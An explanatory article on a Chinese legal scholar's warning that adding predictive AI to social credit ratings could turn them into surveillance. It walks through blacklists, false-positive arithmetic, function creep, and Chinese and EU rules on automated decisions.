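# Lin Jianxing's warning that AI could turn China's social credit system into surveillance

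## China's social credit system and how AI could be added to it

In October 2026, Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate at Sichuan University's law school, published an article in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University* on the effects of adding AI to governments' scoring of citizens. He argued that doing so can make agencies more efficient, but warned that without strict rules on data and strong oversight, it could turn a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. This account comes from *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), a summary by the Indian news agency IANS of a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

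China's social credit system is a collection of records, blacklists, rewards and penalties meant to make people, firms and officials keep their legal and financial obligations. Lin writes about only one part of it, social rating, which turns a person's recorded conduct into a score or grade. There is no national score. In *China's social credit score*, the analyst Brussee describes the system as fragmented, barely digitised and aimed mainly at businesses. He attributes the popular picture of a single score covering everything a person does more to foreign anxieties about technology than to anything the Chinese government has built.

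### Origins

The system dates from the early 2000s, when Chinese officials took ideas from FICO in the United States and Schufa in Germany, two companies whose scores lenders use to judge borrowers. In response to fraud, fake goods and food scandals, officials then widened the aim from lending to honesty in general. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan running to 2020 that covered government, business, society and the courts. Shen, a law professor at Peking University, writes in *社会信用体系建设的法治之道* that after the plan, scattered local experiments spread across the country at unprecedented speed.

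### The four parts and who runs them

In *Social Credit System in China*, Kuo (2024) divides the system into a financial branch led by the central bank and a social governance branch led by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency.

The financial branch works like credit bureaus elsewhere. The central bank's Credit Reference Center keeps a database of loans and repayments, which lenders consult. A late payment normally stays on the record for five years after the borrower clears the debt, as a central bank official explained in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In December 2025 the bank relaxed this rule for people hurt by the pandemic. Under the People's Bank of China's *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025), the database stopped showing overdue payments of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025, provided the borrower repaid in full by the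 end of March 2026.

Blacklists belong to the NDRC's branch, although the courts and individual ministries compile them. A blacklist is an official list of people or firms that have committed a defined breach, such as ignoring a court judgment. Joint punishment is when other agencies restrict someone because one agency has listed them. *Rule of Trust*, a 2018 law article by Chen, Lin and Liu (Ching-Fu Lin, a scholar in Taiwan, not Lin Jianxing), divides the process into gathering information, sharing it between agencies, labelling people and imposing sanctions jointly. The process relies on a single identifier, which for individuals is the national identity card number, so that a court, a tax office and a ticket seller can be sure they mean the same person.

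A third part consists of compliance records on firms and on the government itself. Sector regulators grade companies in areas such as tax, food safety and environmental protection, and many local governments combine these records into one rating per firm. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, compared several of these ratings and found that compliance with the law carries the most weight in all of them, over 40 per cent. A good rating brings fewer inspections and quicker paperwork. In Changde, a city in Hunan province, firms with the lowest grade cannot apply for government-funded projects. In March 2026, the State Council's General Office released its *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) to help bring company ratings together.

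The system also keeps records on public bodies. The General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025) tells authorities to record breaches of faith by government departments, for example in procurement or in attracting investors, and to limit those departments' access to public funds. Cities receive a score out of 100, and a centre under the NDRC ranks them every month.

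The local programmes that score residents are the part of the social credit system that most resembles its image abroad. City governments design and run them, and only a minority of cities have one. Most of the programmes now offer rewards such as parking discounts or library loans without a deposit.

Commercial scores are separate from the official system, although some scholars count them as a type of social credit. The best known, Sesame Credit, uses machine learning to calculate a user's score. It comes from Ant Financial, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. The central bank refused Sesame Credit a licence for credit reporting, and *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, found that the state kept private technology firms out of building the official system. This distinction matters for Lin's warning because commercial scores already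 make predictions from unconventional data. Yang's *On the Inclusive and Prudent Regulation of Platform Personal Credit Scores* lists privacy and algorithmic discrimination among their risks.

The official system mostly uses public credit information, the records that government bodies may lawfully collect and share for social credit purposes. Kuo counts twelve types in the 2021 national catalogue, including court rulings, contract performance, professional titles and honours. Authorities already had most of this on file before the digital age, and the main difficulty was getting offices to share their files with each other.

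### One debtor on the court blacklist

Suppose a builder owes a supplier 300,000 yuan. The supplier sues and wins, and the court orders the builder to pay by a certain date. He does not pay, so the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts closed about 10.5 million enforcement cases in 2025.

The court now looks for his assets and decides whether to put him on its list of "dishonest" judgment debtors. According to the Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the legislature, courts do not list people who have nothing to pay with, and they can give a grace period to someone who is willing to pay and has some prospect of doing so. But if the builder has money and hides it or refuses to hand it over, the court adds him to the list.

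The court also issues an order against luxury spending, which bars him from flying or taking the fastest trains. He has to give his identity number to buy a ticket, and the booking system blocks the sale when it finds that number on the court's list. According to researchers at the University of Cologne, his name may also be displayed on websites and in public places. Other agencies add their own restrictions, under a slogan that Kuo translates as "dishonest in one area, facing restrictions everywhere".

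The court can temporarily suspend the spending order if the debtor has a good reason. One man got his order suspended by claiming that he needed medical treatment, then went abroad to gamble, and the authorities prosecuted him for it. Refusing to comply with a judgment is itself a crime, and courts convicted 4,461 people of it in 2025. Cao (2026) reports in *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings* that the courts now work with more than ten government agencies as debtors shift wealth into virtual or cross-border assets.

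The court removes the builder's name from the list once he pays, or once he reaches a settlement with the supplier and carries it out. He can then book a flight again. The list shrank for the first time in 2024 and by a further 5.2 per cent in 2025.

None of these steps needs AI. One judge found that the builder owed money, and another official found that he could pay but refused to. The computer at the ticket counter acts automatically, but it only looks up a number and carries out a decision people have already made. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the social credit system used no AI, real-time data or automated decisions, contrary to what many foreign reporters had claimed. Three years later, MERICS still called it the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring projects and said it relied on human investigations and reports.

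Shen argues that joint punishment often breaches the principle of proportionality and the rule against tying a penalty to an unrelated matter. Chen and colleagues object that it adds sanctions to those the law already provides. Both objections would apply even if the system used no computers or AI.

### A points rule and a predictive model

Local scoring programmes usually calculate scores by adding and subtracting points, without AI. The clearest published example is a county-level city of one million people in the northeast that researchers call "Meritown" to protect its identity. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, describes the city's 2019 rules. Every adult starts with 1,000 points. Of the 389 rules, 124 add points and 265 deduct them, and the total places a person on one of eight levels from AAA down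 to D. A public school teacher who gives paid private lessons loses 20 points, while helping with disease control during the pandemic earned 100. Some offences lower a person's level directly, such as a drunk driving conviction, which moves a resident from AAA to B.

Residents can understand and check the Meritown rules, although the rules may be unfair and officials can rewrite them to suit the current campaign. An official chose each point value in advance, and each deduction refers to a particular act. A resident with the rulebook and a record of her own conduct can therefore recalculate her score and appeal if it is wrong. The data often come from neighbourhood staff writing down what they saw, such as who put out the rubbish properly.

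A predictive model instead derives its weights from past outcomes. Suppose a city wants to predict which residents will ignore a court judgment next year. Engineers gather past records showing everything the city knew about each resident at the time, such as income, unpaid bills and changes of job or address, and whether that person later defied a court. Software then repeatedly adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. For a new resident, the finished model returns a probability, perhaps 7 per cent. Someone still has to choose the probability at which the city will act.

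No official wrote those weights, and perhaps nobody can explain them. A resident's probability could rise because he moved house twice, though moving house breaks no rule. Using data to infer people's traits or predict what they will do is called profiling. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person with little or no human judgment. A speed camera that triggers a fine makes an automated decision without profiling anyone. A caseworker who uses a risk score to decide whom to visit relies on profiling, but the decision is still hers. A system that did both would refuse the benefit or send the police because of a forecast that no one had checked.

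Lin, as IANS summarises him, describes social rating as data mining that converts online and offline activity into scores and then uses them to predict behaviour. That description fits a predictive model much better than it fits Meritown. It is hard to establish how many Chinese cities have moved from a system like Meritown's to a predictive one. Of the four personal scoring programmes that Chen and Grossklags examined closely, those in Yiwu and Changde use plain addition and subtraction (in Changde, a charitable donation adds 20 points and smoking where it is banned subtracts 30). Hainan province discloses too little to tell. Hangzhou, whose score has more than five million registered users, has a big data laboratory that keeps testing and refining its formula. The researchers presume that this formula is more complex, but the city does not publish it, so they could not show that it learns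 from data or predicts anything. Their article also says the social credit system makes growing use of AI and facial recognition, but it bases this on policy documents and earlier literature, not on these four cases.

A kind of forecasting is more visible in the system's treatment of companies. Zhejiang province sorts about 2.65 million firms by risk, with 186,000 of them (7 per cent) in the high-risk class, and inspectors use the results to choose whom to visit. Brussee notes that these ratings determine how closely officials watch a firm but do not blacklist it. Applying the same method to residents would require little that is new. Shared records and a common identity number already exist, but a model trained on them does not. Such models are already in use or planned elsewhere in Chinese government. *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China* contrasts tools that need machine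 learning and very large training sets with those functions of social credit that still depend on ordinary bureaucratic data entry. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) cites a university's 2025 proposal to predict "social governance incidents" from reports of people's personality traits.

Prediction also introduces a kind of mistake that the court blacklist does not have. A model can flag people who would not have done what it predicted, and when the predicted act is rare, these false positives can outnumber the correct warnings even if the model is good. In a city of one million where 1,000 people will commit an offence next year, a model might catch 90 per cent of them and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 future offenders and 9,990 other people, so about eleven in every twelve people on its list would be there by mistake.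 A stricter threshold would shorten the list but miss more of the offenders.

Blacklists also contain errors, such as outdated or incomplete entries, but these are errors about the past, so the builder can correct one by showing a receipt that proves he paid. A resident flagged for something he has not yet done has no such document, and if the authorities intervene early, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

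## Lin Jianxing's argument, step by step

English-language readers learned of Lin's article through news reports. On 1 November 2026, IANS condensed the *South China Morning Post* report, and Indus Age, an Indian newspaper in Australia, ran a story under the same headline. The wording in the IANS story is therefore probably not Lin's own.

A research project on social governance models and institutional innovation in Sichuan province funded the study. Social governance is the Chinese government's term for keeping order and providing services in local communities. Lin's aims, as IANS reports them, fit such a project. He sets conditions for using social ratings responsibly, and IANS reports no call to abolish them. IANS also mentions no survey, experiment or dataset of his own. It presents the article as an argument about what could happen, with Anhui province's platform for finding poor households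 as one example, so the article's case depends heavily on how well each step leads to the next.

Lin too describes the social credit system as fragmented, not as a single national system. He cites earlier research which found that only a limited number of cities rate residents' behaviour, so his warning is about what AI could do to a practice that most cities have not adopted.

### From activity to decision

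The argument has four steps. First, residents' online and offline activity becomes data. Software then turns the data into a score. The authorities use the score to judge risk and predict behaviour, and the prediction guides an administrative or regulatory decision.

A woman who rents a flat in a city that rates its residents might, over a year, pay her electricity bill late twice, volunteer at a clinic and change jobs. The electricity company, the clinic and the social insurance office would each record what concerns them, without needing AI. Digital services add to such records because every payment or application creates one. *Rating villagers' morality* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2026) describes this process in rural China, where digital utilities and services now shape everyday routines and a data scoring system rates villagers' morals. AI becomes important when the raw material is video, speech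 or free text. Nobody in a city office could watch every street camera, but software can pick out the woman's face as she walks to the shops and log the time.

To combine the woman's records, the city needs only her identity number and agencies that are willing to share them. A spreadsheet is then enough to take off ten points for each late bill and add twenty for the volunteering, so she ends the year with the score she began with.

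Her score describes her conduct over the past year. Whoever wrote the rulebook chose the points to encourage or discourage behavior, and nobody had to check whether people with low totals go on to break more rules. An official might still read the score as a sign of how reliable she will be. A proper forecast needs a model trained on what earlier residents went on to do. This does not strictly require modern AI, since lenders were using simple formulas to predict default decades ago. Machine learning lets a city use far more variables, and the woman's volunteering might not affect the forecast at all, while her change of job might count against her.

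An official can act on the forecast as easily as software can, so the decision needs neither AI nor further data. Either way, a decision based on a forecast comes before the act it is meant to prevent. IANS does not attribute to Lin the stronger claim that authorities could restrict people's rights before those people have broken any law, and the effect it does report is less visible.

Lin observes that ratings can influence how people fare in health care, financial services, lending and access to government programmes, even though they may not appear to affect legal rights or obligations directly. Suppose the hospital in the woman's city lets residents with good ratings pay after treatment and asks everyone else for a deposit. Her right to treatment has not changed. But if she is short of cash that week, the deposit may keep her away, and there is no refusal for her to appeal against.

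If nine patients in ten pay afterwards, the deposit works as a penalty for the tenth. The objection that a city may offer a perk to which nobody has a right is fair, but it is convincing only as long as few people receive the perk. Yang Jianxun (2026), in *Distinction and cooperation between public and private laws*, proposes a rule that could cover such cases. People could demand an explanation when automated decisions in the public sphere harm their basic rights, directly or indirectly. In purely private dealings, Yang would give this right only to people who have a specific legal relationship with the decision-maker and whose interests the decision seriously affects.

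### What Lin expects AI to improve and to endanger

Lin grants that AI would make ratings more useful by strengthening risk assessment and making agencies more efficient. Ratings could then help governments see what citizens need, anticipate risks and spend public money where it does the most good. Twenty social workers cannot visit every household in a city, and the families in most trouble do not always apply for help. IANS links the study to a 2025 State Council action plan, which calls for gradually introducing AI into government services and for more "proactive" governance. To act before anybody applies or complains, an office has to predict who will need attention, and that prediction creates both the benefit and the danger.

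Law professor Zhang Qingbo adds an advantage that IANS does not list in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* (2025), an article on digital technology in government regulation. He argues that automated systems treat like cases alike and remove the regulator's favouritism and moods. This is a serious point because the social credit system has relied on human judgment, which MERICS noted in 2021 left room for individual and political influence over decisions.

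Against these gains Lin sets three dangers: opacity, discrimination and large-scale surveillance.

A score can be opaque because the authority keeps the formula secret, as Hangzhou does, or because the model is so complicated that even its engineers cannot explain a particular result. Publishing the formula ends the secrecy but does little to make a complicated model easier to understand. Once the formula is public, residents can also lower their risk scores by changing only what it measures. This is harmless or even desirable in a points system, because the city wants people to do the things on the list, but a predictive model may become less accurate once people learn to avoid its warning signs. Lin asks for transparent procedures. Zhang more specifically wants agencies to publish and explain their algorithms and to keep audit trails, which are logs that let an inspector reconstruct how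 the system reached a decision.

Lin links discrimination to the quality of data and algorithms, saying that poor data or a badly designed model could produce inaccurate assessments and unfair outcomes. In *Towards algorithmic justice*, Mao Junxiang and Guo Min (2026) argue instead that algorithmic discrimination is an old social inequality appearing in a new place, rather than the result of faults internal to the technology.

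An invented example shows why the disagreement matters. Two districts each have 10,000 residents, 200 of whom break a certain rule each year. Inspectors patrol the eastern district more heavily and catch 120 offenders there, against 60 in the west. Every entry in the records is correct, but a model trained on them will rate eastern residents as twice as risky. If the city then sends more inspectors east, the apparent gap will widen in next year's records. Checking the entries for mistakes would not reveal the problem, because the distortion comes from where the inspectors went.

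The problem is harder when the model's predictions are accurate. If poor people default on loans more often because they are poor, lenders who follow an accurate forecast will give them less credit and help to keep them poor. Mao and Guo therefore see algorithmic discrimination as a barrier to social mobility, and they recommend taking protected characteristics into account in algorithmic decisions. An engineer who does not know which residents belong to a disadvantaged group cannot measure whether the model treats them worse, or correct for it. But the government must then hold more sensitive data about the people it wants to protect.

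This leads to surveillance because a predictive model can use any information that correlates with the outcome, so the office that runs it always has a reason to collect more. A points rulebook needs information only about the acts it lists, and a clerk who learns which books a resident reads has nowhere to enter it. The Guizhou Normal University patent that China Media Project found, which proposes a way to predict "social governance incidents," includes people's "long-term emotional states" and their exposure to "negative cultural influences" among its possible inputs. It does not specify how anyone would gather data on those influences. Agencies could limit collection by testing whether each new kind of data improves the forecasts and dropping whatever does not. Zhang's demand that governments collect information only in proportion to their need would also support such limits.

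### How often a forecast would be wrong

Lin emphasizes reliable algorithms. How reliable they would have to be depends on how rare the predicted breach is, because when a breach is rare, a larger share of the people flagged will be false positives. The figures here are hypothetical.

A city has 1,000,000 residents, and 1 per cent of them (10,000 people) will commit a breach next year. The city's model flags 80 per cent of those people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 8,000 people correctly and 49,500 (5 per cent of 990,000) incorrectly. Only about 14 per cent of the 57,500 people flagged will commit a breach.

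In general, if *b* is the share of residents who will commit the breach, *s* the share of them the model catches and *f* the share of other residents it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are correct is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *s* and *f* held at 80 and 5 per cent, the answer changes greatly with *b*:

| Residents who will commit the breach | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
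|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 80% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | about 14% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 49,950 | about 1.6% |

The same model could be quite good at predicting late payment of bills, which is common, and nearly useless as grounds for punishing people over a rare crime. An overall accuracy figure can hide this. If 1 per cent of residents commit the crime, the model classifies about 95 per cent of residents correctly, but a model that flagged nobody would classify 99 per cent correctly.

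Better AI would help. If 1 per cent of residents commit the breach, the city would have to cut its rate of wrongful flags from 5 per cent to about 0.8 per cent for half the flags to be correct. If only one in a thousand does, the rate would have to fall to about 0.08 per cent. Whether any model could achieve this depends on the behaviour it is predicting. Some breaches follow from long-standing habits or debts, but others follow from a quarrel or a lost job that no database could have recorded in advance.

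The list is useful even at 14 per cent. People on it are about fourteen times as likely to commit the breach as the average resident, so a city deciding whom to offer debt advice would do far better using the list than choosing at random. A wrongly flagged person would lose perhaps half an hour to an unnecessary visit. If the city instead used the list to refuse loans or public housing, it would penalise 49,500 people for something they were never going to do. The same model, with the same error rate, can therefore produce both the benefits and the dangers Lin describes, depending on how officials treat the people it flags.

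Having staff check each name, the obvious safeguard, would occupy about ten full-time officials for a year, at twenty minutes for each of the 57,500 files. It is also unclear what they would check, since the breach has not happened yet. With that workload, reviewers may simply approve the model's output.

Some forecasts also bring about what they predict. *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance* (2026) lists the self-fulfilling prophecy among four paradoxes of government by algorithm. If a model wrongly marks a shopkeeper as likely to default, every bank may refuse him credit, and he may then run out of cash and default. The city would record this as a correct prediction, so the harm the model caused would raise its measured accuracy.

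### How a rating tool could become a surveillance tool

Lin's central warning is that the social credit system's purpose could change as authorities build detailed profiles from people's digital footprints. Such a change is generally called function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it.

Suppose a city builds a database of incomes, hospital bills and job losses to find families who qualify for benefits but have not claimed them. The next year, the housing office asks for a copy to see which tenants may fall behind on rent. Later, a neighbourhood security office wants to know which residents are angry enough to protest, and it starts by looking for recent job losses and large medical debts. No one has collected any new information, and each office could say it hoped to prevent trouble.

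Meeting the housing office's request takes only a shared file. Function creep is older than AI and can happen with paper cards. AI makes it easier, because engineers can keep the same inputs and change only the outcome that the model learns to predict. They could take a model that predicts who will need benefits and retrain it to predict who will protest. For that, the city would need records of past protesters, which would probably have to come from the police.

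So several things, most of them administrative, would have to change for social rating to turn into surveillance. Agencies would have to pass on data they gathered for other purposes, somebody would have to train a model to predict a new outcome, and an office with power over residents would have to start acting on the results. The fragmentation Lin describes gives some accidental protection, since an office cannot misuse records it has never received, but each project that links databases to improve services weakens it.

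The safeguards IANS reports from Lin are transparent procedures, reliable algorithms and clear limits on administrative power. Zhang's article is more exact, proposing that agencies share information only for a specific purpose and only in proportion to it. Zhang also favours building legal requirements into the software's design. In the example, the benefits database would then reject the security office's query, and an official who wanted the data would have to change the system openly instead of asking a colleague for a copy.

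However, a purpose rule restricts little if the stated purpose is broad. If the city declares that its database serves "social governance", finding a family without benefits and watching a potential protester both fall within that purpose. The change Lin fears could then happen without any agency breaking the rule.

*From Datafication to Data State* treats social credit as a lesson for democracies, where uncontrolled data surveillance could also prepare the ground for what it calls a data state. On this view, the risk comes from collecting and linking data without limits, and it would be wrong to dismiss the Chinese system as an extreme case that no one else will copy.

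### Other Chinese scholars on the same risks

Lin's worry is not new in China. Wang Xiuzhe (2021), in *大数据背景下社会信用体系建构中的政府角色重新定位*, argued that social credit was expanding state power at the expense of citizens' rights over their information. The government gathers the information, evaluates people's credit and organises the joint punishment, and big data gives it more power at each stage. Wang saw a drift from governing with society towards regulating it, a kind of function creep that needed no predictive model. Wang also cites a 2016 newspaper article by Fu Weigang, published a decade before Lin's, which warned that expanding credit reporting could produce a "moral dossier" on citizens.

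Recent papers on AI in government often discuss benefits first, then risks and remedies, as Lin's does. Jiang Qiqin and Yu Weiyuan (2026), in *Risks in Grassroots Social Governance Empowered by Artificial Intelligence Technology and the Counter-measures*, say AI brings new vitality to neighbourhood governance before they turn to its risks. Cao Dongying (2025), in *Risk management of introducing pre-trained language models into digital government construction*, expects language models to improve communication between officials and the public and make decisions more rational, but warns that they could intrude on citizens' data rights and blur who is responsible when something goes wrong. Blurred responsibility would matter for ratings too, since the agency could blame the software for a resident's bad score while the software company blames the agency's data.

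These papers suggest that a Chinese academic who publishes such criticism is not an outlier, though there are too few of them to show how widely scholars or officials share it. Lin differs mainly in applying the criticism to the scoring of residents and focusing on prediction. Zhang describes a similar process in regulation, in which devices monitor, agencies pool the information and software issues a decision, but that decision is about what someone has already done.

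The *Paradoxes* article goes further than Lin does in IANS's account. It argues that government by algorithm removes political questions from politics, and it calls for political control over the systems. The choice of threshold in the worked example is one such question. If the city lowers the threshold, the model catches more offenders but also flags more innocent people. Better data cannot settle how many innocent people are worth flagging to catch one more offender.

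Zhang would also give people a right to refuse decisions made by algorithms alone. This right would help the woman in the rented flat if software rejected her application for public housing. It would help her much less if an official rejected it after looking at her score, because the decision would then formally be the official's.

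## What Chinese and European law say about scoring people

Lin asks for clear limits on administrative power, and Chinese law already contains some. A resident with a bad score might first try to invoke them in court.

### Suing over a score

People in China can sue an agency over an administrative act that infringes their rights. But in a 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law, the Supreme People's Court listed acts that courts should not review. These include acts with no actual effect on a person's rights and duties, acts with no legal effect outside the government, and preparatory steps such as research before a decision.

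A score could fall into any of these categories. If a city's model rates the woman in the rented flat as likely to fall behind on her rent, the rating itself imposes no fine and cancels no licence. The city can argue that the rating has changed nothing yet, that only officials see it, and that it just helps them prepare later decisions. A judge who accepts any of these arguments will dismiss the case without considering whether the rating is correct. Lin observes that ratings can shape how people fare without appearing to touch their rights, and that appearance can also keep a rating from being reviewed in court.

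The counter-argument is that she can sue over the rating's consequences. If the housing office rejects her application because of the rating, she can challenge the rejection as an ordinary administrative act. The office must prove that it acted lawfully and hand over the evidence and rules it relied on. The court can annul the rejection if the main evidence is insufficient or the result is plainly unreasonable. She can also ask the court to examine the document that set up the rating scheme, if that document ranks below a formal government regulation.

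People can sometimes challenge a preliminary step in court. In 2016 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case from Leshan, a city in Sichuan, where the social insurance office had suspended its decision on whether a man's death in a traffic accident was a work injury. The suspension was only procedural, but it left his father with no final decision to contest. The local court heard the case and annulled the suspension. Under the guiding case, courts should accept a suit over a procedural act if it clearly affects someone's rights and suing over the final decision cannot help. A resident could argue that this covers a score that continues to affect how officials treat her.

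These routes work best when she has received a refusal and knows that the score caused it, but a refusal letter may give some other reason. They work badly when the score brings extra visits, a slower queue or a deposit, because nobody has issued a decision. Even if she wins, the court annuls only that one refusal, and the rating stays in the database for the next office to use.

Judges are also reluctant to question software. *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构* (Fu Chuangyu, 2025), an article on when officials may fully automate decisions, cites a 2019 Shanghai judgment to show that courts usually check only whether the agency followed the legal procedure and whether the system's result plainly violates logic or science. Fu also cites a case in which the court ruled against the police. Zhuhai's rules allowed fines of 200 to 500 yuan for drivers who block traffic by failing to move their cars after an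 accident, but the police platform was set to 500 every time. The court held the fine unlawful because the police had not weighed the circumstances. Finding the same rigidity in a trained model would probably take an expert, because it would be harder for a judge to spot than a fixed fine.

Zhang doubts that review after the event can be the main safeguard, because it multiplies disputes, it cannot always restore what people have lost, and reviewers without technical knowledge tend to defer to the agency. He therefore wants most of the limits to apply before an agency starts using a system.

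### Rules on personal data and automated decisions

The most important of these limits are in the Personal Information Protection Law, which has applied to companies and state bodies since November 2021. It defines automated decision-making to include software that analyses or assesses people's habits, interests, finances, health or credit standing and then makes a decision. A model that rates residents and decides what they receive fits this definition well.

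Article 24 requires such decisions to be transparent and their results fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. Another article requires the organisation to assess the likely effects on people before it starts.

How far Article 24 applies depends largely on the words "major" and "only". A hospital deposit may not count as a major effect, and a city can say that software did not decide alone if an official clicked to approve the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar problem in 2023, when the German company Schufa argued that it merely produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Chinese courts could read Article 24 the same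 way, but its wording does not require them to.

Zhang would give people an explanation even when the effect is not major, because other Chinese laws already require agencies to give reasons for any penalty or refused licence. He would limit the right to refuse automated decisions to those that cost a person more than a set sum, stop a business from operating or bar someone from an occupation. Yang Jianxun's proposal to include indirect harm to basic rights would cover more of the cases that worry Lin.

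State bodies must also stay within their legal powers and process personal information only as far as their statutory duties require. Like everyone else, they need a clear purpose and may use only data directly related to it. But they do not need a person's consent to process data when carrying out their statutory duties.

Zhang applies these rules strictly to data sharing. In his example, a food safety office should not give the officers who police street trading the information it collects to keep food safe. He would allow sharing for a different purpose only if a law or a State Council regulation authorises it, or if an important public interest makes it necessary. Even then, he thinks an agency should preferably answer a specific query rather than hand over its raw data. He argues that the State Council's regulation on sharing government data does not give this authorisation, because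 it sets no conditions for sharing personal information.

On Zhang's reading, the security office in the earlier example could not simply copy the benefits database to look for likely protesters. The office would probably reply that keeping public order is its statutory duty. The law also requires it to show that the copying is necessary, but someone has to enforce that requirement.

Enforcement is weaker against the state than against companies. A company that seriously violates the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of its annual turnover. If a state body violates the law, a higher office or the data protection authorities order it to correct the violation, and the officials responsible may face discipline. When a district office violates the law while collecting data for a rating scheme, the higher office that should correct it may be the city government that ordered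 the scheme.

### Rules on blacklists and penalties

A second group of limits concerns social credit itself. In December 2020 the State Council's General Office issued guidance to rein in agencies that had invented their own lists and punishments. Officials may treat conduct as dishonest only on the basis of a document with legal effect, such as a court judgment, an arbitral award or a penalty decision. Penalties that reduce people's rights or add to their duties need a basis in laws, regulations or central policy, and their severity must match the breach.

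A forecast fails the first of these tests, because no court or agency can have ruled on something that has not happened. Officials who follow the guidance therefore cannot blacklist anyone on the basis of a model's prediction. This is the clearest Chinese rule against punishing people for what they are predicted to do. However, the guidance is a policy document, not a statute, so it binds officials mainly through their superiors.

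To apply the guidance, the authorities have kept two national lists since 2021. One catalogues public credit information, with the twelve types of record that Kuo counted, and the other sets out the permitted penalties. Provinces can add to both through legislation. Kuo found 20 provincial-level governments with social credit laws and two more with published drafts. These laws generally define social credit as compliance with legal and contractual duties, but Chongqing's law and the draft in Sichuan, Lin's province, also include keeping promises, which is much vaguer.

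The first edition of the penalty list contained 14 measures in three groups. One group reduces people's rights, for example by barring them from an industry or from luxury spending. Another covers steps that banks and other private organisations take on their own initiative, such as lending more cautiously. The group that matters most for Lin's warning includes closer supervision and exclusion from awards, preferential policies and convenient procedures. The list classes these as ordinary management that does not reduce anyone's rights, so agencies may use them as their work requires.

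A risk score could affect people mainly through measures in this group. The city could put the woman under closer supervision, with an inspector visiting every month, without finding that she had done anything wrong. If she sued, the city could cite the official classification as evidence that the visits had no actual effect on her rights.

The catalogue does limit the data available to a model. For instance, an office could not collect people's emotional states as public credit information, because the catalogue does not list them. But a model can infer a lot from court rulings and broken contracts, which it does list. An agency could also present its model as a tool for welfare or public security and argue that the catalogue does not apply.

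The 2025 reforms continue this approach. The 23 measures in the March opinions from the party and State Council extend credit records to all kinds of organisations and people, and repeat that penalties need a legal basis and must fit the breach. In June, a State Council plan made it easier for people and firms to clear their records. It divides breaches into minor, general and serious ones, and limits publication to one year for general breaches and three years for serious ones. The plan helps someone like the builder, but not a resident with a bad forecast, because that resident has no breach to correct.

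### The unfinished Social Credit Law

A national statute could turn these policies into rights that people can enforce. The NDRC and other bodies published a draft for public comment in November 2022. The draft did not define social credit clearly, as Kuo points out, but it defined dishonesty as dishonest behaviour that state bodies have confirmed in accordance with the law. Under that definition, a forecast would not count as dishonesty, although agencies could still use forecasts to decide whom to watch.

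The draft has made little visible progress since then. NPC Observer, a website that tracks China's legislature, still listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026 on its page *Social Credit System Development Law*. The bills named in *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, concern matters such as social assistance, childcare and road safety. In August the legislature's Standing Committee considered ten bills, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), and the ten described in Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) do not include a social credit law. Central policy documents, provincial laws and general statutes therefore still govern the system in late 2026.

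Passing the law could give residents a right to see and contest their records, but it could also provide the legal basis that many penalties now lack, so it would not necessarily weaken the system.

### When officials may leave a decision to software

Article 24 lets people object to an automated decision, but it does not specify which decisions an agency may automate. Fu argues that the article cannot serve as a general legal basis for automated government because it covers both companies and agencies. He proposes different conditions for different kinds of automation.

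| What the software does | Example | What Fu would require |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a rule that leaves no choice | A fine for driving on a day when the car's number plate is restricted | Notice and genuine consent |
| Acts on a decision an official has already made | Automatic penalties for someone on a blacklist | Notice and genuine consent |
| Applies official guidelines on how to use discretion | A speeding penalty that rises with the speed | Authorisation in law |
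| Uses a model trained on data | A forecast of who will break a rule | A statute that sets out the purpose, conditions and method |

A person who does not consent in the first two cases would get a human decision instead. The legislature could waive the need for consent if the effect on people is small and the gain in efficiency is large.

The scheme separates the court blacklist, where an official has already judged the builder, from the predictions Lin fears. Fu gives three reasons for treating trained models most strictly. Outside firms usually design them and may not implement the law as intended, the models learn from past cases and may miss what is special about a new one, and flawed data can make them biased. He would also require the public benefit to clearly exceed the risk of harm. Since hardly any Chinese statute specifies which decisions agencies may fully automate, a city that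 let a model refuse benefits on its own would fail Fu's test today.

Agencies have acted without such authority. In a case that reached a court in Changchun, the traffic police had linked their system to a national database of drug users and automatically cancelled the driving licences of people who appeared in it. Fu says this automation had neither legal authorisation nor the drivers' consent, and he thinks the decisions should therefore be void. Courts have been more lenient. In Shenzhen, a police system marked a car as due for scrapping, and the vehicle office cancelled its plates without notifying the owner. The court called this a minor procedural violation and let the cancellation stand.

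Zhang would instead keep software from making any decision that involves discretion or takes away someone's liberty, because it cannot weigh the details of a case or sympathise with a person in difficulty. Fu replies that human officials who follow guidelines can be just as rigid, and that software at least applies the guidelines equally to everyone. Fu's point is convincing for a speeding fine, where little matters except the speed and the road, but less so for a decision about a family's housing, where the important fact may be one that nobody thought to put in the guidelines.

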